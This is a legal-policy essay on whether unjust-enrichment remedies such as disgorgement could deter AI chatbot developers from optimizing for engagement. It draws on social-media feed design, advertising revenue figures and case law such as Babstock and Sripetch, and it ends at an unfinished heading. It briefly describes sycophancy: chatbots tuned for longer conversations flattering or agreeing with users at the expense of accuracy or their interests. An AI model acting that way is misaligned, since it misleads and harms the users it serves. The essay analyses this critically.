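# Could restitution and disgorgement change AI developers' incentives to optimize for engagement?

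## Engagement optimization and the legal remedies that take away profits

Engagement optimization is the practice of training, selecting or designing a system so that people use it more, through longer sessions, more messages or more return visits. Social media companies built their feeds this way, and AI chatbot companies have some of the same reasons to do it. Unjust enrichment is the part of private law that deals with benefits a person has no right to keep. If a court could take away what a company earned by keeping people talking under this law, would the company train its chatbot differently?

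### Engagement in a feed and in a chatbot

A recommendation feed is a list of posts or videos that software picks and orders separately for each user. In a guide to these systems for judges, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues describe the process as a loop. The platform gathers data on what a user does. A model compares the data with patterns across millions of other users and predicts what will hold this person's attention. The software ranks items by these predictions, and whatever the user does next becomes new data. A pause or a rewatch counts as a sign of preference, even if the user only put the phone down. Autoplay and infinite scroll remove the points at which people would otherwise stop.

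The same guide compares a feed to a grocery store that rearranges its shelves as each customer walks past, lengthening the candy aisle for anyone who lingers there. The store arranges the candy but doesn't make it. Costello and colleagues rely on that distinction to separate the content, which users supply, from the platform's design, which determines who sees it.

Unlike a platform that ranks other people's posts, a chatbot company can tune the content itself, because its model writes every reply. It can adjust how long replies run, how warm they sound, how readily they agree, and whether they close with a question that invites another message. A developer might include a measure of use in the training objective, the quantity that training adjusts the model to increase. It might instead build several versions and keep the one that people use most in an A/B test, which gives randomly chosen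 users different versions and compares what they do. Or it can leave the model unchanged and add features around it, such as a memory of past conversations or a notification that calls the user back. One feared by-product is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests.

Heavy use of a chatbot does not prove that anyone optimized for it, since people also go back to a chatbot because it fixed their spreadsheet. This complicates the analysis that follows, because a better product and a more compulsive one can produce the same rise in messages and the same revenue.

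### How use becomes money

Chatbot companies earn from use in several ways, and some of them tie income to time much more tightly than others.

Subscriptions tie it loosely. Meta charges $20 to $100 a month for Muse Wonder, the model it sells to users of its Muse agent, according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches AI Model To Power Digital Assistants* (2026). Under a flat fee, one more message brings in nothing that day and costs the company some computing. Use pays off later, when the customer renews or moves to a dearer plan. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, advertising is still a small addition to subscriptions and sales to businesses. The company ended November 2026 with about $50 billion in annualized revenue, unchanged from two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). ("Annualized" means that someone has taken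 the recent pace and stretched it over twelve months. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic do the sum differently, as Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports*, explains, so their figures do not compare directly.)

Advertising ties income more closely to the time users spend, because each additional exchange provides another chance to show an ad and more information about what the user might buy. Costello and colleagues explain that social media platforms choose ads through an automated auction, based on each advertiser's bid and the predicted chance that the user will respond. Suppose one advertiser offers $2 for a click and has a 1% chance of getting it, while another offers $1 and has a 3% chance. The first ad is worth 2 cents to the platform and the second 3 cents, so the lower bidder wins. Platforms therefore want users to spend more time, which allows more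 auctions, and to provide more data, which improves the predictions.

OpenAI now runs a business of this kind, having started selling ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October the system covered 83 countries and had more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how a language model infers what the user wants over several turns of conversation before an auction picks the ad. In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also tested showing ads while ChatGPT processes a prompt.

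OpenAI's advertising revenue has grown quickly. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualized advertising revenue of $1 billion and more than 1 billion weekly users. In early December, the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the annualized figure was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The later figure may be a seasonal peak. Even if it holds, it is about 6% of OpenAI's revenue, or roughly $3 a year for each weekly user, which is very little for any one person to sue over.

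Google sells ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October Google extended these ads to ten more countries and, in the United States, began placing them under follow-up questions as well. Google's separate chatbot app, Gemini, seems likely to get ads too. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) and *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) describe a job listing for an engineering director to build Gemini ads based on the user's conversation. Google later made the job title less explicit but left the description unchanged.

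Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. Meta (2025) gave the example of a user who chats about hiking and then sees ads for hiking boots, and said that it would not use conversations about health, religion, politics and some other sensitive topics to show ads. Users cannot opt out, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users at the time. For Muse, its newer agent, Meta plans free access for most people, subscriptions for some, and fees from businesses on purchases that Muse helps bring about, according to *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S). A fee on a completed purchase rewards Meta for finishing the task, whether or not that takes many messages.

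Developers also gain from use in ways that don't appear as sales. Facebook's revised privacy policy covers the prompts people type, the replies they get and the feedback they give (Naidu, 2025, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*). Such records can help a developer train its next model as well as target ads. Investors valuing a young company look at how many users it has and how often they return, so engagement can raise its share price years before it makes a profit. To take away the gains from engagement, a court would have to decide whether those gains include a better model or a higher share price.

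### What a court can order

A simple example shows how the remedies differ. Rosa pays a warehouse owner $400 to store her delivery van for the winter, and by mistake she pays the bill twice. The warehouse owner knows he has no permission to drive the van, but he uses it to make deliveries for his own customers. He takes in $8,000 and spends $3,000 on fuel and wages, for a profit of $5,000. In spring Rosa gets the van back with $300 of wear. She had no plans to use it over the winter and has lost nothing else.

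Damages compensate a victim for a loss, so Rosa would get $300. If a court could award only damages, the owner would still be $4,700 ahead and would have a reason to do it again next winter. Disgorgement is an order to give up the net profit from a wrong, regardless of how much the victim lost. The owner would have to give up the full $5,000, which would go to Rosa in a private suit.

Lawyers use "restitution" broadly for any recovery measured by the defendant's benefit, which makes disgorgement one kind of restitution. It's clearer to use the word mainly for returning what the claimant handed over, which here is the second $400.

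A civil penalty goes to the state, and a statute sets the amount. If the penalty were $500 for each delivery without a commercial permit and the owner made twenty, he would owe $10,000, which matches neither his gain nor Rosa's loss. An injunction is an order to do or stop doing something. A judge could order the owner to leave the van alone, or a software company to remove a feature.

Rosa's claims to the $400 and the $5,000 have different legal bases, and much of the argument about chatbots depends on the difference. The $400 was a duplicate payment from Rosa, and no contract or gift entitles the owner to keep it. She can recover it through a claim for unjust enrichment even though he did nothing wrong when he received it. The $5,000 came from his customers, so she can claim it only through disgorgement, as a remedy for his wrongful use of her van. If he had earned the same money with his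 own van, she would have no claim to it.

A chatbot user is in a similar position. The user may be able to reclaim a subscription fee if the company had no right to keep it, but has to identify a legal wrong to claim the company's advertising profits, which came from advertisers.

### The Restatement's rules

American courts often take their rules on restitution and disgorgement from the *Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment*, published in 2011 by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. A restatement summarizes case law and binds only courts that have adopted it. The bold 1937 predecessor presented restitution as a third branch of the law of obligations, next to contract and tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud), as McCamus recounts in a paper also titled *The Restatement (Third) of Restitution and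 Unjust Enrichment*.

Under section 1 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution, a person who is unjustly enriched at the expense of another is liable in restitution. The claimant need not have lost anything. Rendleman and Laycock's *Brief of Reporter and Advisers to Restatement (Third) of Restitution* cites the official comment, under which "at the expense of" can also mean "in violation of the other's legally protected rights". Courts have applied the phrase that way. In a 1968 trademark case, a maker of cheap beer had infringed the mark of a well-known Scotch whisky. The court awarded the brewery's profits to the whisky producer, even though the producer could not show any lost sales because the two did not compete.

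That case comes from *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars* (Laycock, Murphy and colleagues, 2026), which collects three centuries of similar decisions. The brief is a work of advocacy, written to support the US securities regulator and oppose a 2023 ruling, *SEC v. Govil*, in which a federal appeals court required proof that investors lost money before the regulator could take a defendant's gains. So some judges have opposed the principle, at least in securities law. Outside securities law, the brief cites many cases, and they are fairly consistent.

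Under section 3 of the Restatement, no one may profit from their own wrong. But a claimant cannot sue on section 3 alone. According to the official comment, it "identifies an outlook and an objective, not a cause of action". Rendleman and Laycock note that the specific rules later in the Restatement generally confine liability for profits to conscious wrongdoers and to people in fiduciary or confidential relationships. (A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put another person's interests first.) Some statutes go further. Under the Copyright Act, for example, even an infringer who did not know of the infringement can be liable for profits.

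Section 44 covers conduct that has no specific rule of its own. It makes a person liable for a benefit gained by consciously interfering with someone's legally protected interests, unless competing legal objectives make liability inappropriate. Such interference includes torts and breaches of other legal duties, but not breaches of contract, and it must be an actionable wrong to the claimant, meaning one for which this claimant could sue. A court can also reduce or refuse an award that would give the claimant an inappropriate windfall. A suit over engagement optimization would probably have to rely on this section or a more specific related section. The difficult requirement is the actionable wrong to the claimant, because a design may be bad for the public, or for users on average, without giving any individual user grounds to sue.

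Under Section 51, the amount owed depends heavily on the defendant's state of mind. Suppose the warehouse owner's nephew had made the deliveries, honestly believing that Rosa had agreed. He would ordinarily owe her the market value of what he used, perhaps $1,200 in rent for a van over the winter, and could keep any remaining profit. His uncle is a conscious wrongdoer, meaning someone who knows he is wronging the claimant or goes ahead despite a known risk of it, so he owes the whole net profit attributable to the wrong. The section's stated aim is to eliminate profit from wrongdoing while avoiding a penalty as far as possible.

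Fiduciaries face the same measure even when they are not at fault. In *Keech v. Sandford*, a 1726 English case that Laycock and colleagues describe, a landlord refused to renew a lease for a child's trust and granted it to the trustee personally. The trustee had caused the child no loss, but he still had to hand over his profits.

It therefore matters what a chatbot company's managers knew. If they learned from an A/B test that a change kept vulnerable users online late into the night, and released it anyway, a claimant would want the test records as evidence. But managers can know that a design does harm without knowing that it violates, or might violate, someone's rights.

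There are broadly three views on whether courts should use these rules against engagement optimization. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, in *Unjust Enrichment by Algorithm*, a 2024 article on social media, argue that courts should strip the profits because companies will keep harmful designs as long as they are profitable. The second view is that the law does not reach such profits, because making a product that people keep using is not a legal wrong. The third is that damages, civil penalties and orders to change the design would work better. The disagreement depends on five questions: whether a user can point to a wrong that the law recognizes; whether anyone can separate the money earned by engagement optimization from the money a merely useful chatbot would have earned; what courts can take from a company that runs at a loss; whether losing the gain deters a company that expects to escape most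 claims; and whether a threat to profits influences the people who decide what the model learns to do.

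## The case for stripping profits from engagement-maximizing design

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan trace the harms of social media to platforms' financial incentives. Platforms recommend divisive, extreme and false posts because such posts hold people's attention. This harm can arise without anyone at these companies wanting it, so the proposal targets their profits. The argument is about social media feeds, but most of it would apply to any company that profits from attention and decides how hard to pursue it.

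### How Facebook came to reward anger

The best evidence for this account comes from inside Facebook. In 2017 users spent as much time on the site as before, but they watched more video and posted and commented less. Executives worried that people would notice how passive they had become and leave. So in 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score for "meaningful social interaction". A like added 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare added 5, and a comment added 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the people involved were, such as 0.5 for a close friend and 0.3 for a stranger.

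In an invented example, a close friend's holiday photo gets 100 likes and scores 100 × 0.5 = 50. A stranger's insult gets 10 likes and 20 furious comments, and it ranks higher because it scores (10 + 600) × 0.3 = 183.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had predicted that people would spend less time on the site but get more out of it. Internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen gave to the Wall Street Journal in 2021 describe a different result. One 2018 memo reported that angry comments on BuzzFeed's posts increased engagement with those posts. Facebook went on to rank posts by the engagement it predicted they would get. Its Civic Integrity Team, which worked against hate speech and disinformation, warned that this ranking favored harmful and false content. The company limited some of the team's fixes to certain countries because it feared losing engagement and income.

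These documents are good evidence that one company knew about the problem and had a financial motive not to fix it. They are weaker evidence for the general claim that "the most socially harmful algorithms are the most profitable", because Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan give no figures comparing what different ranking formulas earned and assume that other platforms work in much the same way.

### Why go after the gain

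A suit for damages needs a victim who can prove a loss. Political polarization may have millions of victims, but none of them could put a dollar figure on their loss. Even if someone could, proving it might cost more than the case was worth. The company's gains, by contrast, are already recorded in money in its own accounts. The public can't see those accounts, but a court can order the company to produce them. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan expect the records to show what a platform earned by recommending particular kinds of content to particular audiences, but their source for this is a news report about one set of advertisements.

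They also prefer a flexible standard to a specific ban. If a legislature outlawed Facebook's 2018 formula, Facebook could get around the ban by adjusting the weights. A court applying the law of unjust enrichment would ask whether the company had profited unjustly, whatever formula it used. Platforms could choose any metric at their own risk, and courts would work out the boundary case by case. The drawback is that a company can't easily tell in advance which profits it may keep, so the threat of losing them gives it little guidance on design.

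Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think that almost any user could sue, because the platform profits by misusing its users' data. Each person's share would be tiny, so users would sue as a class. Whoever led the case would get a modest reward, and the class would split the rest equally. They see this as enforcing a bargain in which people exchange their data for a free service, so a company that misuses the data should hand over what it made. If dividing the money was impractical, a court could send it to a related charity, such as one that teaches online safety. Nongovernmental organizations could also sue, and so could state attorneys general, as forty of them did in the tobacco litigation. With so many possible plaintiffs, a platform could not protect itself by winning over a single regulator.

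### Three kinds of unjust profit

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan apply the doctrine to illegal discrimination, the abuse of vulnerable users, and personalization that harms society. Of these, only discrimination is clearly an existing legal wrong.

US law forbids discrimination in advertisements for jobs and housing. An advertiser on Facebook could discriminate openly, by excluding an age group, or indirectly, by choosing zip codes that track race. In 2019 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a federal agency, found that job advertisements on Facebook had discriminated against women and older workers. But the press release that Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan cite attributes the violations to the employers, not Facebook. An experiment supports their argument better. Researchers placed advertisements with neutral settings, and Facebook's delivery system still showed openings for supermarket cashiers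 mostly to women.

The category of vulnerable users covers children, teenagers and victims of human trafficking. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan describe viral "challenges" such as the blackout challenge, in which young people restrict their breathing until they pass out. TikTok has taken down hashtags for some of these challenges, but they argue it did so only once the damage or the bad publicity became too great. The Federal Trade Commission polices deceptive advertising to children, but Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan identify no legal duty that a platform breaks by recommending a video of a dangerous stunt. They infer from the "clear harmfulness" of the videos that the profit must be unjust.

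Social harm is the broadest category. In a 2023 summary for the legal site Lawfare, Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan illustrate it with the nine weeks between the 2020 presidential election and the attack on the US Capitol. Facebook broke up its Civic Integrity Team on December 2 and relaxed other safeguards while posts calling for violence spread. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan would call Facebook's profits unjust because it chose its algorithm knowing that it promoted false and dangerous content, because it removed protections that had worked, and because the risk was grave and the outcome terrible. A claimant would not have to prove that Facebook caused the attack, which would be the hardest part of an ordinary injury suit. But Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan don't tie any of these factors to an existing legal duty, and they leave courts to develop the test.

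Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan rely on *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing his will. No New York statute barred a murderer from inheriting, but the court refused to let Palmer profit and gave his share to his two aunts. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan read the case as proof that courts can take away gains that legislators failed to prohibit. It supports them only in part, because everyone agreed that Palmer had committed a crime and the court had to decide only whether he could keep the proceeds. In a case about a feed or a chatbot, the parties would also dispute whether the company had done anything wrong.

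### What the figures count

Several of the examples used to argue for disgorgement are meant to show that gains are easy to count. An internal Facebook report found that the company had sold more than $150,000 of advertisements promoting the sale and sexual exploitation of trafficking victims. Journalists at Wired calculated that between July 2018 and April 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, took in and kept at least $30.3 million from advertisements bought by accounts that it later removed for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", meaning that they belonged to networks that misled people about who was behind them.

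Both figures are revenue rather than profit. They are easy to total because each advertisement has a buyer and a price. The larger one is less than 0.03% of the $113.6 billion that Facebook earned from advertising in 2022 alone.

For engagement optimization, the relevant sum is the extra money a company earned because its design kept people longer, and no invoice records it. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan admit that calculating this is harder than adding up advertisers' payments, and in the Lawfare piece they write that it "will not be a simple feat". They answer that courts make similar calculations every day, such as when they estimate an injured worker's lost earnings. That may be right, but they don't work through such a calculation for any platform.

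YouTube has run advertisements for companies such as Adidas and Hershey before extreme videos, and one proposal would count that income as unjust. Even in this supposedly simple case, the amount is hard to determine. Suppose an advertisement brings in 2 cents, and the viewer would otherwise have watched a cooking video with an advertisement worth 1.5 cents. YouTube received 2 cents but gained only half a cent by recommending the extreme video. A court would have to choose between those amounts. The same kind of problem arose in *Rodriguez v. Google*, a privacy class action.

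### What they expect platforms to do

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan predict that if courts took these profits, platforms would look for other metrics to optimize that still make money but do less damage. In their view, platforms have no reason to maximize engagement other than advertising profit. They also expect companies to rebuild teams like Facebook's Civic Integrity Team and bring back limits on how fast content spreads. Before the 2020 election, for example, Facebook limited each user to 100 group invitations a day. It lowered the limit to 30 afterwards, as groups claiming the election had been stolen grew.

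In the days after the vote, Facebook changed its ranking to give more weight to a publisher score called "news ecosystem quality", which lifted outlets such as the New York Times and NPR and reduced the spread of disinformation. It reversed the change in December. So a platform can quickly change what it optimizes for, and can change back once the pressure has passed. This doesn't show that disgorgement would supply enough pressure, and Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan offer no case in which it did.

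The trafficking advertisements may be a better test of their theory. By their account, Facebook acted only when Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from the App Store. It had known since at least 2018 that traffickers used its services. The company did respond to money, but the threatened loss was far larger than the $150,000 it had earned from the advertisements. An order to repay that amount would have left it no worse off than if it had never sold them.

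### From feeds to chatbots

Much of this also applies to chatbots. A developer that earns more from longer conversations has a reason to tolerate a model that flatters people. The harm might be months of lost sleep or a neglected friendship, which is no easier to value in money than polarization. The developer's gain may be easier to estimate, because the developer holds the revenue records and the test results.

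The case for a flexible standard is probably stronger for chatbots than for feeds. If a law forbade developers to train a model to prolong conversations, a developer could instead train a reward model on users' ratings, then use its scores to train the chatbot toward high-scoring replies. If people rate flattery highly, the resulting chatbot might prolong conversations in much the same way, even though the developer never measured their length.

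A chatbot developer would also find it harder to use Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defense, because the law shields US online services from liability for what other people post, and the developer's own model writes every reply. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan accept that the statute rules out holding platforms responsible for the harmful posts themselves, so they target the promotion of posts to vulnerable audiences.

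The argument fits subscriptions less well. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan leave the paid versions of social platforms out of their analysis because the business model is different. Excluding subscriptions in the same way would leave out most of OpenAI's revenue. Their claim that only advertising profit explains the pursuit of engagement is also less convincing for a chatbot, because a developer may track use simply to learn whether people find the product helpful.

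Gordon-Tapiero (2025) offers a wider list of gains in *Unreal and Unjust*, which proposes that courts take profits from companies whose AI tools produce deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). These companies gain from subscription fees, the prompts and files that users supply, a higher valuation, and the money they save by leaving out safeguards such as watermarks. The developer of a chatbot built for engagement can gain in the first three ways too, and may also save money by skipping tests for sycophancy or emotional dependence.

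Gordon-Tapiero describes the enrichment as "current and concrete", but this fits only the subscription fees well. A valuation is investors' guess about future profits, and nobody has set a price on a prompt. The article's $67.05 billion valuation of Google's DeepMind illustrates the problem, because its source is a stock page for DeepMind Platform, which appears to be an unrelated company listed in South Korea.

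Engagement-maximizing design also differs from deepfakes in whom it harms. Deepfakes typically hurt someone other than the user, and Gordon-Tapiero argues that some users pay partly for the power to hurt others. A person who stays up all night talking to a chatbot is both the customer and the one harmed, and may have enjoyed the conversation.

Gordon-Tapiero also mentions a lawsuit much closer to engagement, which Nevada's attorney general filed against YouTube in June 2025. It alleges that the company designed a highly addictive platform and unjustly enriched itself at the expense of the children who used it. A state, and not only legal scholars, is now making this argument, though a court may not accept it.

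Other recent scholarship on generative AI deals with the material used to train models. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan (2025), in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment*, discuss people whose creative work developers used for training without consent or payment. *Private Law Design for New Technology* (2025) addresses how the law can compensate them fairly without preventing useful innovation, and Roberts (2026) examines the New York Times's attempt to obtain disgorgement and destruction remedies against OpenAI. Writers and publishers have an advantage over chatbot users in such disputes because they can point to something of theirs that the company took.

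### A narrower version from privacy law

Privacy scholars turned to gain-based remedies because courts often dismiss privacy suits early when the plaintiff can't show a concrete harm. Scholz (2019) argues in *Privacy Remedies* that the normal remedy for a privacy violation is restitution, measured by what the company gained, and that a plaintiff who could probably recover on that basis should be allowed to proceed even if the court doubts there is any loss to compensate. In Scholz's view, stronger privacy rights achieve little unless people have a remedy they can use.

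Chao (2021), in *Privacy Losses as Wrongful Gains*, argues more specifically that customers should be able to claim what a company gains by breaking its promises about their data. They could claim the profit if a phone company sells their location data after promising not to, or the savings if a company skimps on the reasonable data security it promised. Chao cites a 2020 decision about Facebook's tracking of logged-out users, in which a federal appeals court held that the company's unjust enrichment under state law was enough of an injury to let the plaintiffs sue. In a later essay, presented in Public Citizen's *Chao paper suggests unjust enrichment claims confer standing, even after TransUnion*, Chao argues that the approach still works after a 2021 Supreme Court ruling that made it harder to sue without a concrete injury. Hu (2023), in *Mainstreaming Unjust Enrichment and Restitution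 in Data Security Law*, argues for such remedies when companies fail to protect personal data.

A promise gives claimants a definite obligation to point to, which they often lack under the broader social media proposal. If a chatbot company's published policy states that it does not train its model to prolong conversations, and the company does so anyway, a user could try Chao's argument. Success would be far from certain, because courts disagree about when unjust enrichment claims are allowed. Some have rejected them because the parties had a contract, and others have held that unjust enrichment is only a remedy and can't support a suit by itself. Chao considers both positions mistaken.

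Chao also examines the calculation more closely. Suppose a company sells its customers' location data, which is wrongful, together with their purchase histories, which is lawful. If the company would otherwise have sold nothing, it owes the whole profit. If a court thinks it fairer to divide the profit, the company owes only the part that came from location data. The company may also argue that it owes nothing, because it would otherwise have rewritten its policy, customers would have clicked "accept" as usual, and it would have earned the same profit.

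Following the legal scholar Mark Gergen, Chao thinks courts should reject this last argument even when the evidence supports it, because an award of zero deters nobody. This matters for chatbot companies, which could make the same argument about deleting one line from a policy. Chao's view also means that a judge can't calculate a wrongful gain from the accounts alone. The judge must first decide what to compare it with, partly on grounds of fairness and deterrence.

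Some later evidence gives reason to doubt that disgorgement alone would make privacy law effective. *Privacy and the Punitive Impulse* (Scholz, 2025) studied privacy tort cases and found a strong correlation between enforcement in the courts and the availability of punitive damages, which courts award to punish rather than to compensate. The correlation can't show that punitive damages caused the enforcement.

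Companies may also be able to avoid liability through their contract terms. After hackers obtained personal information from more than 75 million PlayStation Network accounts, customers' claims against Sony included breach of contract and unjust enrichment. The court dismissed both because Sony's privacy policy had disclaimed responsibility for keeping the data safe. A chatbot company could just as easily disclaim any promise about engagement. But contract terms generally can't excuse gross negligence or the violation of a statute, and Chao concludes that the theory's future may depend on finding such wrongs.

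## The objection that earning from engagement is not a legal wrong

Skeptics of disgorgement may accept that designing a chatbot for long conversations is bad for some users, but they deny that a court can take the company's profits unless the company has violated someone's legal rights. They see such a chatbot much like a novel whose chapters all end on cliffhangers. The novelist is trying to keep people reading and earns more if it works, but nobody thinks a reader who stayed up late can claim the royalties. The skeptics' best authority is a Canadian case about gambling machines.

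### The Canadian gambling case

The governments of Canada's four Atlantic provinces own Atlantic Lottery Corporation, which operates video lottery terminals. York University's *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc v Babstock* (2020) describes these as electronic versions of games such as slot machines. Two players, Douglas Babstock and Fred Small, sued on behalf of everyone in Newfoundland and Labrador who had paid to play in the previous six years. They argued that the corporation should have warned players of risks including addiction and suicidal thoughts (Mondaq, 2020). They also alleged that the machines were addictive by design (MLT Aikins, *A Long Waive Goodbye*). They sought the corporation's profits from the machines rather than the money players had lost, and put those profits at $60 million to $90 million a year.

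The players' suit would be close to the one that Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose if the gambling machine were a chatbot. Two lower courts let the suit proceed, but the Supreme Court of Canada ended it before trial in *Atlantic Lottery Corporation Inc. v. Babstock* (2020). The court assumed that everything the players alleged was true and still held, by five votes to four, that they had no claim. It unanimously rejected their main theory.

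That theory relied on "waiver of tort", an old name for a victim's choice to take a wrongdoer's gain instead of damages. The players argued that it let them claim the profits of careless conduct without proving that the carelessness had hurt them. Justice Russell Brown, writing for the majority, answered that disgorgement is only a remedy, so a claimant must first establish a wrong. In a negligence case, harm is part of the wrong. "There is no right to be free from the prospect of damage," Brown wrote, in a passage that BC Injury Law's *Supreme Court of Canada* reprints. A driver who runs a red light and narrowly misses a pedestrian therefore owes the pedestrian nothing.

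Brown also objected on practical grounds that, if exposure to a risk were enough, any one player could claim the corporation's entire gain. Suppose 10,000 people played and the profit was $60 million. The first to sue could ask for all of it, and the judge would have no reason to prefer that player to the other 9,999. A class action could divide the money among the players, but it would not establish that they were entitled to it.

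The players also argued that the corporation had broken its contract with them. According to the summary in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2020), the majority accepted that a court can sometimes take away the profits a defendant made by breaking a contract. But it can do so only if other remedies are inadequate, and it should ask whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in stopping the profitable activity. The majority saw nothing exceptional in this case, in which the players had paid for a gambling game and had not received exactly what they paid for.

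Four judges disagreed about the contract claim. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for them, would have let the players try to prove that the contract contained unwritten promises that the machines were not inherently dangerous, that the corporation would warn of any danger, and that it would act in good faith. Unlike negligence, breaking a contractual promise is a legal wrong even if it causes no loss. Karakatsanis thought a trial judge might award the players the corporation's profits because the alleged breach was deliberate and selfish, the players were vulnerable, and their losses might be impossible to calculate, since the machines kept no record of who used them or how much each person lost.

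A claim to the profits of an allegedly addictive design came within one vote of going to trial. Even the dissenters, however, would not have let the class seek a single total award, because nobody had proposed a way to estimate what the corporation would have earned without the breach. A chatbot company logs every message, which makes it easier to reconstruct each person's use and harder to argue that individual losses are unknowable. If it has run A/B tests, it may also have the data to estimate what it would have earned without the disputed design, which the Canadian players lacked.

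The ruling doesn't bind American courts, and it is narrower than it first appears. It rejected a claim to the defendant's profits for negligence that caused no loss, as Fasken (2020) stresses, but did not decide whether someone injured by negligence could choose those profits over damages. Torkin Manes points to the players' failure to allege that proper warnings would have changed what they spent. Mondaq reports that disgorgement remained a potential remedy in a later British Columbia defamation suit because defamation is an established wrong, although the defendants argued that the ruling had excluded disgorgement for all torts.

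A user who can prove that a chatbot's design caused a breakdown is therefore better placed than Babstock was. But such users are probably a small share of those who talked for longer than they meant to, and the company earned its money from all of them.

### Wrongs that cost the victim nothing

American law helps claimants more, though it is easy to overstate how much. The most important recent authority, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sripetch v. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)* (2026), overturned the *Govil* requirement that the SEC prove investor losses.

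A statute lets the SEC seek "equitable relief" for the benefit of investors. Equity is the body of rules that separate English courts developed for cases in which ordinary remedies such as damages were inadequate. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the Supreme Court held that equitable relief can include disgorgement, but only within equity's traditional limits. The SEC could take only net profits, not total revenue, and it had to seek the money for victims. Before the decision, it had often paid the money into the Treasury.

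Ongkaruck Sripetch had run fraudulent schemes involving at least 20 penny-stock companies. In some of them he and his partners bought cheap shares, promoted them to the public, and sold when the price rose. He agreed that a court could order disgorgement, but objected when the SEC asked for more than $4.1 million. He argued that under *Liu* the money had to go to victims, and that there were no victims because the SEC had no evidence that any investor had lost money.

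All nine justices rejected the argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a victim, for this purpose, is someone whose legally protected interests the defendant has invaded, whether or not they lost money. He relied on cases between private parties. In Kentucky in 1936, a man ran tours of a cave, about a third of which lay under his neighbor's land. The neighbor had no way into the cave from his own property, but the court gave him a third of the profits. In Washington State in 1946, a company used someone else's egg-washing machine without permission. The owner had no use for the machine at the time but still recovered the company's profits from using it.

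Sripetch also argued that disgorgement is supposed to restore the status quo, which it can't do if investors end up richer than they started. Gorsuch answered that a court in such a case has to choose whose status quo to restore. It can return the wrongdoer to his position before the wrong, which courts of equity have traditionally preferred, or it can let him keep the money because his victim is no poorer.

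This is consistent with the Canadian decision, although the two seem opposed. In both countries, the claimant has to prove a wrong, but has to prove a loss only if loss is an element of that wrong. Taking tourists under a neighbor's land is a trespass even if it causes no harm, whereas carelessness is a tort only if it hurts someone. A user who complains that a company carelessly built a compulsive chatbot must therefore still prove harm after *Sripetch*. The reasoning could help a great deal if the complaint is that the company secretly used private messages it had no right to use.

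*Sripetch* also involved a securities statute and a government plaintiff. It gives chatbot users no new right to sue, and it doesn't bind state courts interpreting their own law of unjust enrichment. *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that Sripetch had conceded that he violated his investors' protected interests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had warned that the SEC might seek profits from violations that invade nobody's interests, but the justices did not decide that issue.

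Still, Gorsuch took his rule from ordinary private cases and the Restatement, so a user's lawyer can cite it whenever a company argues that a user who lost no money can't claim its profits. A company's better argument is that it violated no right of the user's. *Sripetch* favors the company on that point, because the Court described interference with a protected interest as the basis of the remedy.

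Justice Clarence Thomas joined the decision but argued in a separate opinion that defendants facing SEC disgorgement should get a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in federal court for claims of the kind that common-law courts once heard, but not for equitable ones. In Thomas's view, Congress made SEC disgorgement a common-law remedy when it listed disgorgement separately from equitable relief in amendments it passed after *Liu*. He also thought the SEC was using it to collect fines. In 2024 the agency won orders for $6.1 billion and returned $345 million to victims. (The SEC told the Court that it had not collected the full $6.1 billion, and suggested that it earmarks 88% of what it does collect for distribution.)

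No other justice joined Thomas, and his argument depends heavily on the wording of the securities statute. But part of the history he relies on could also weaken private claims. He wrote that the old equitable action for a defendant's profits was mostly for people whose fiduciary had misused their property, and that bank customers generally could not bring it against their bank. A chatbot user resembles a bank customer more than the beneficiary of a trust. If federal courts came to treat private disgorgement claims as common-law claims too, users could still win, but a jury might decide the claims, and some companies might prefer a judge.

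### The user got something in return

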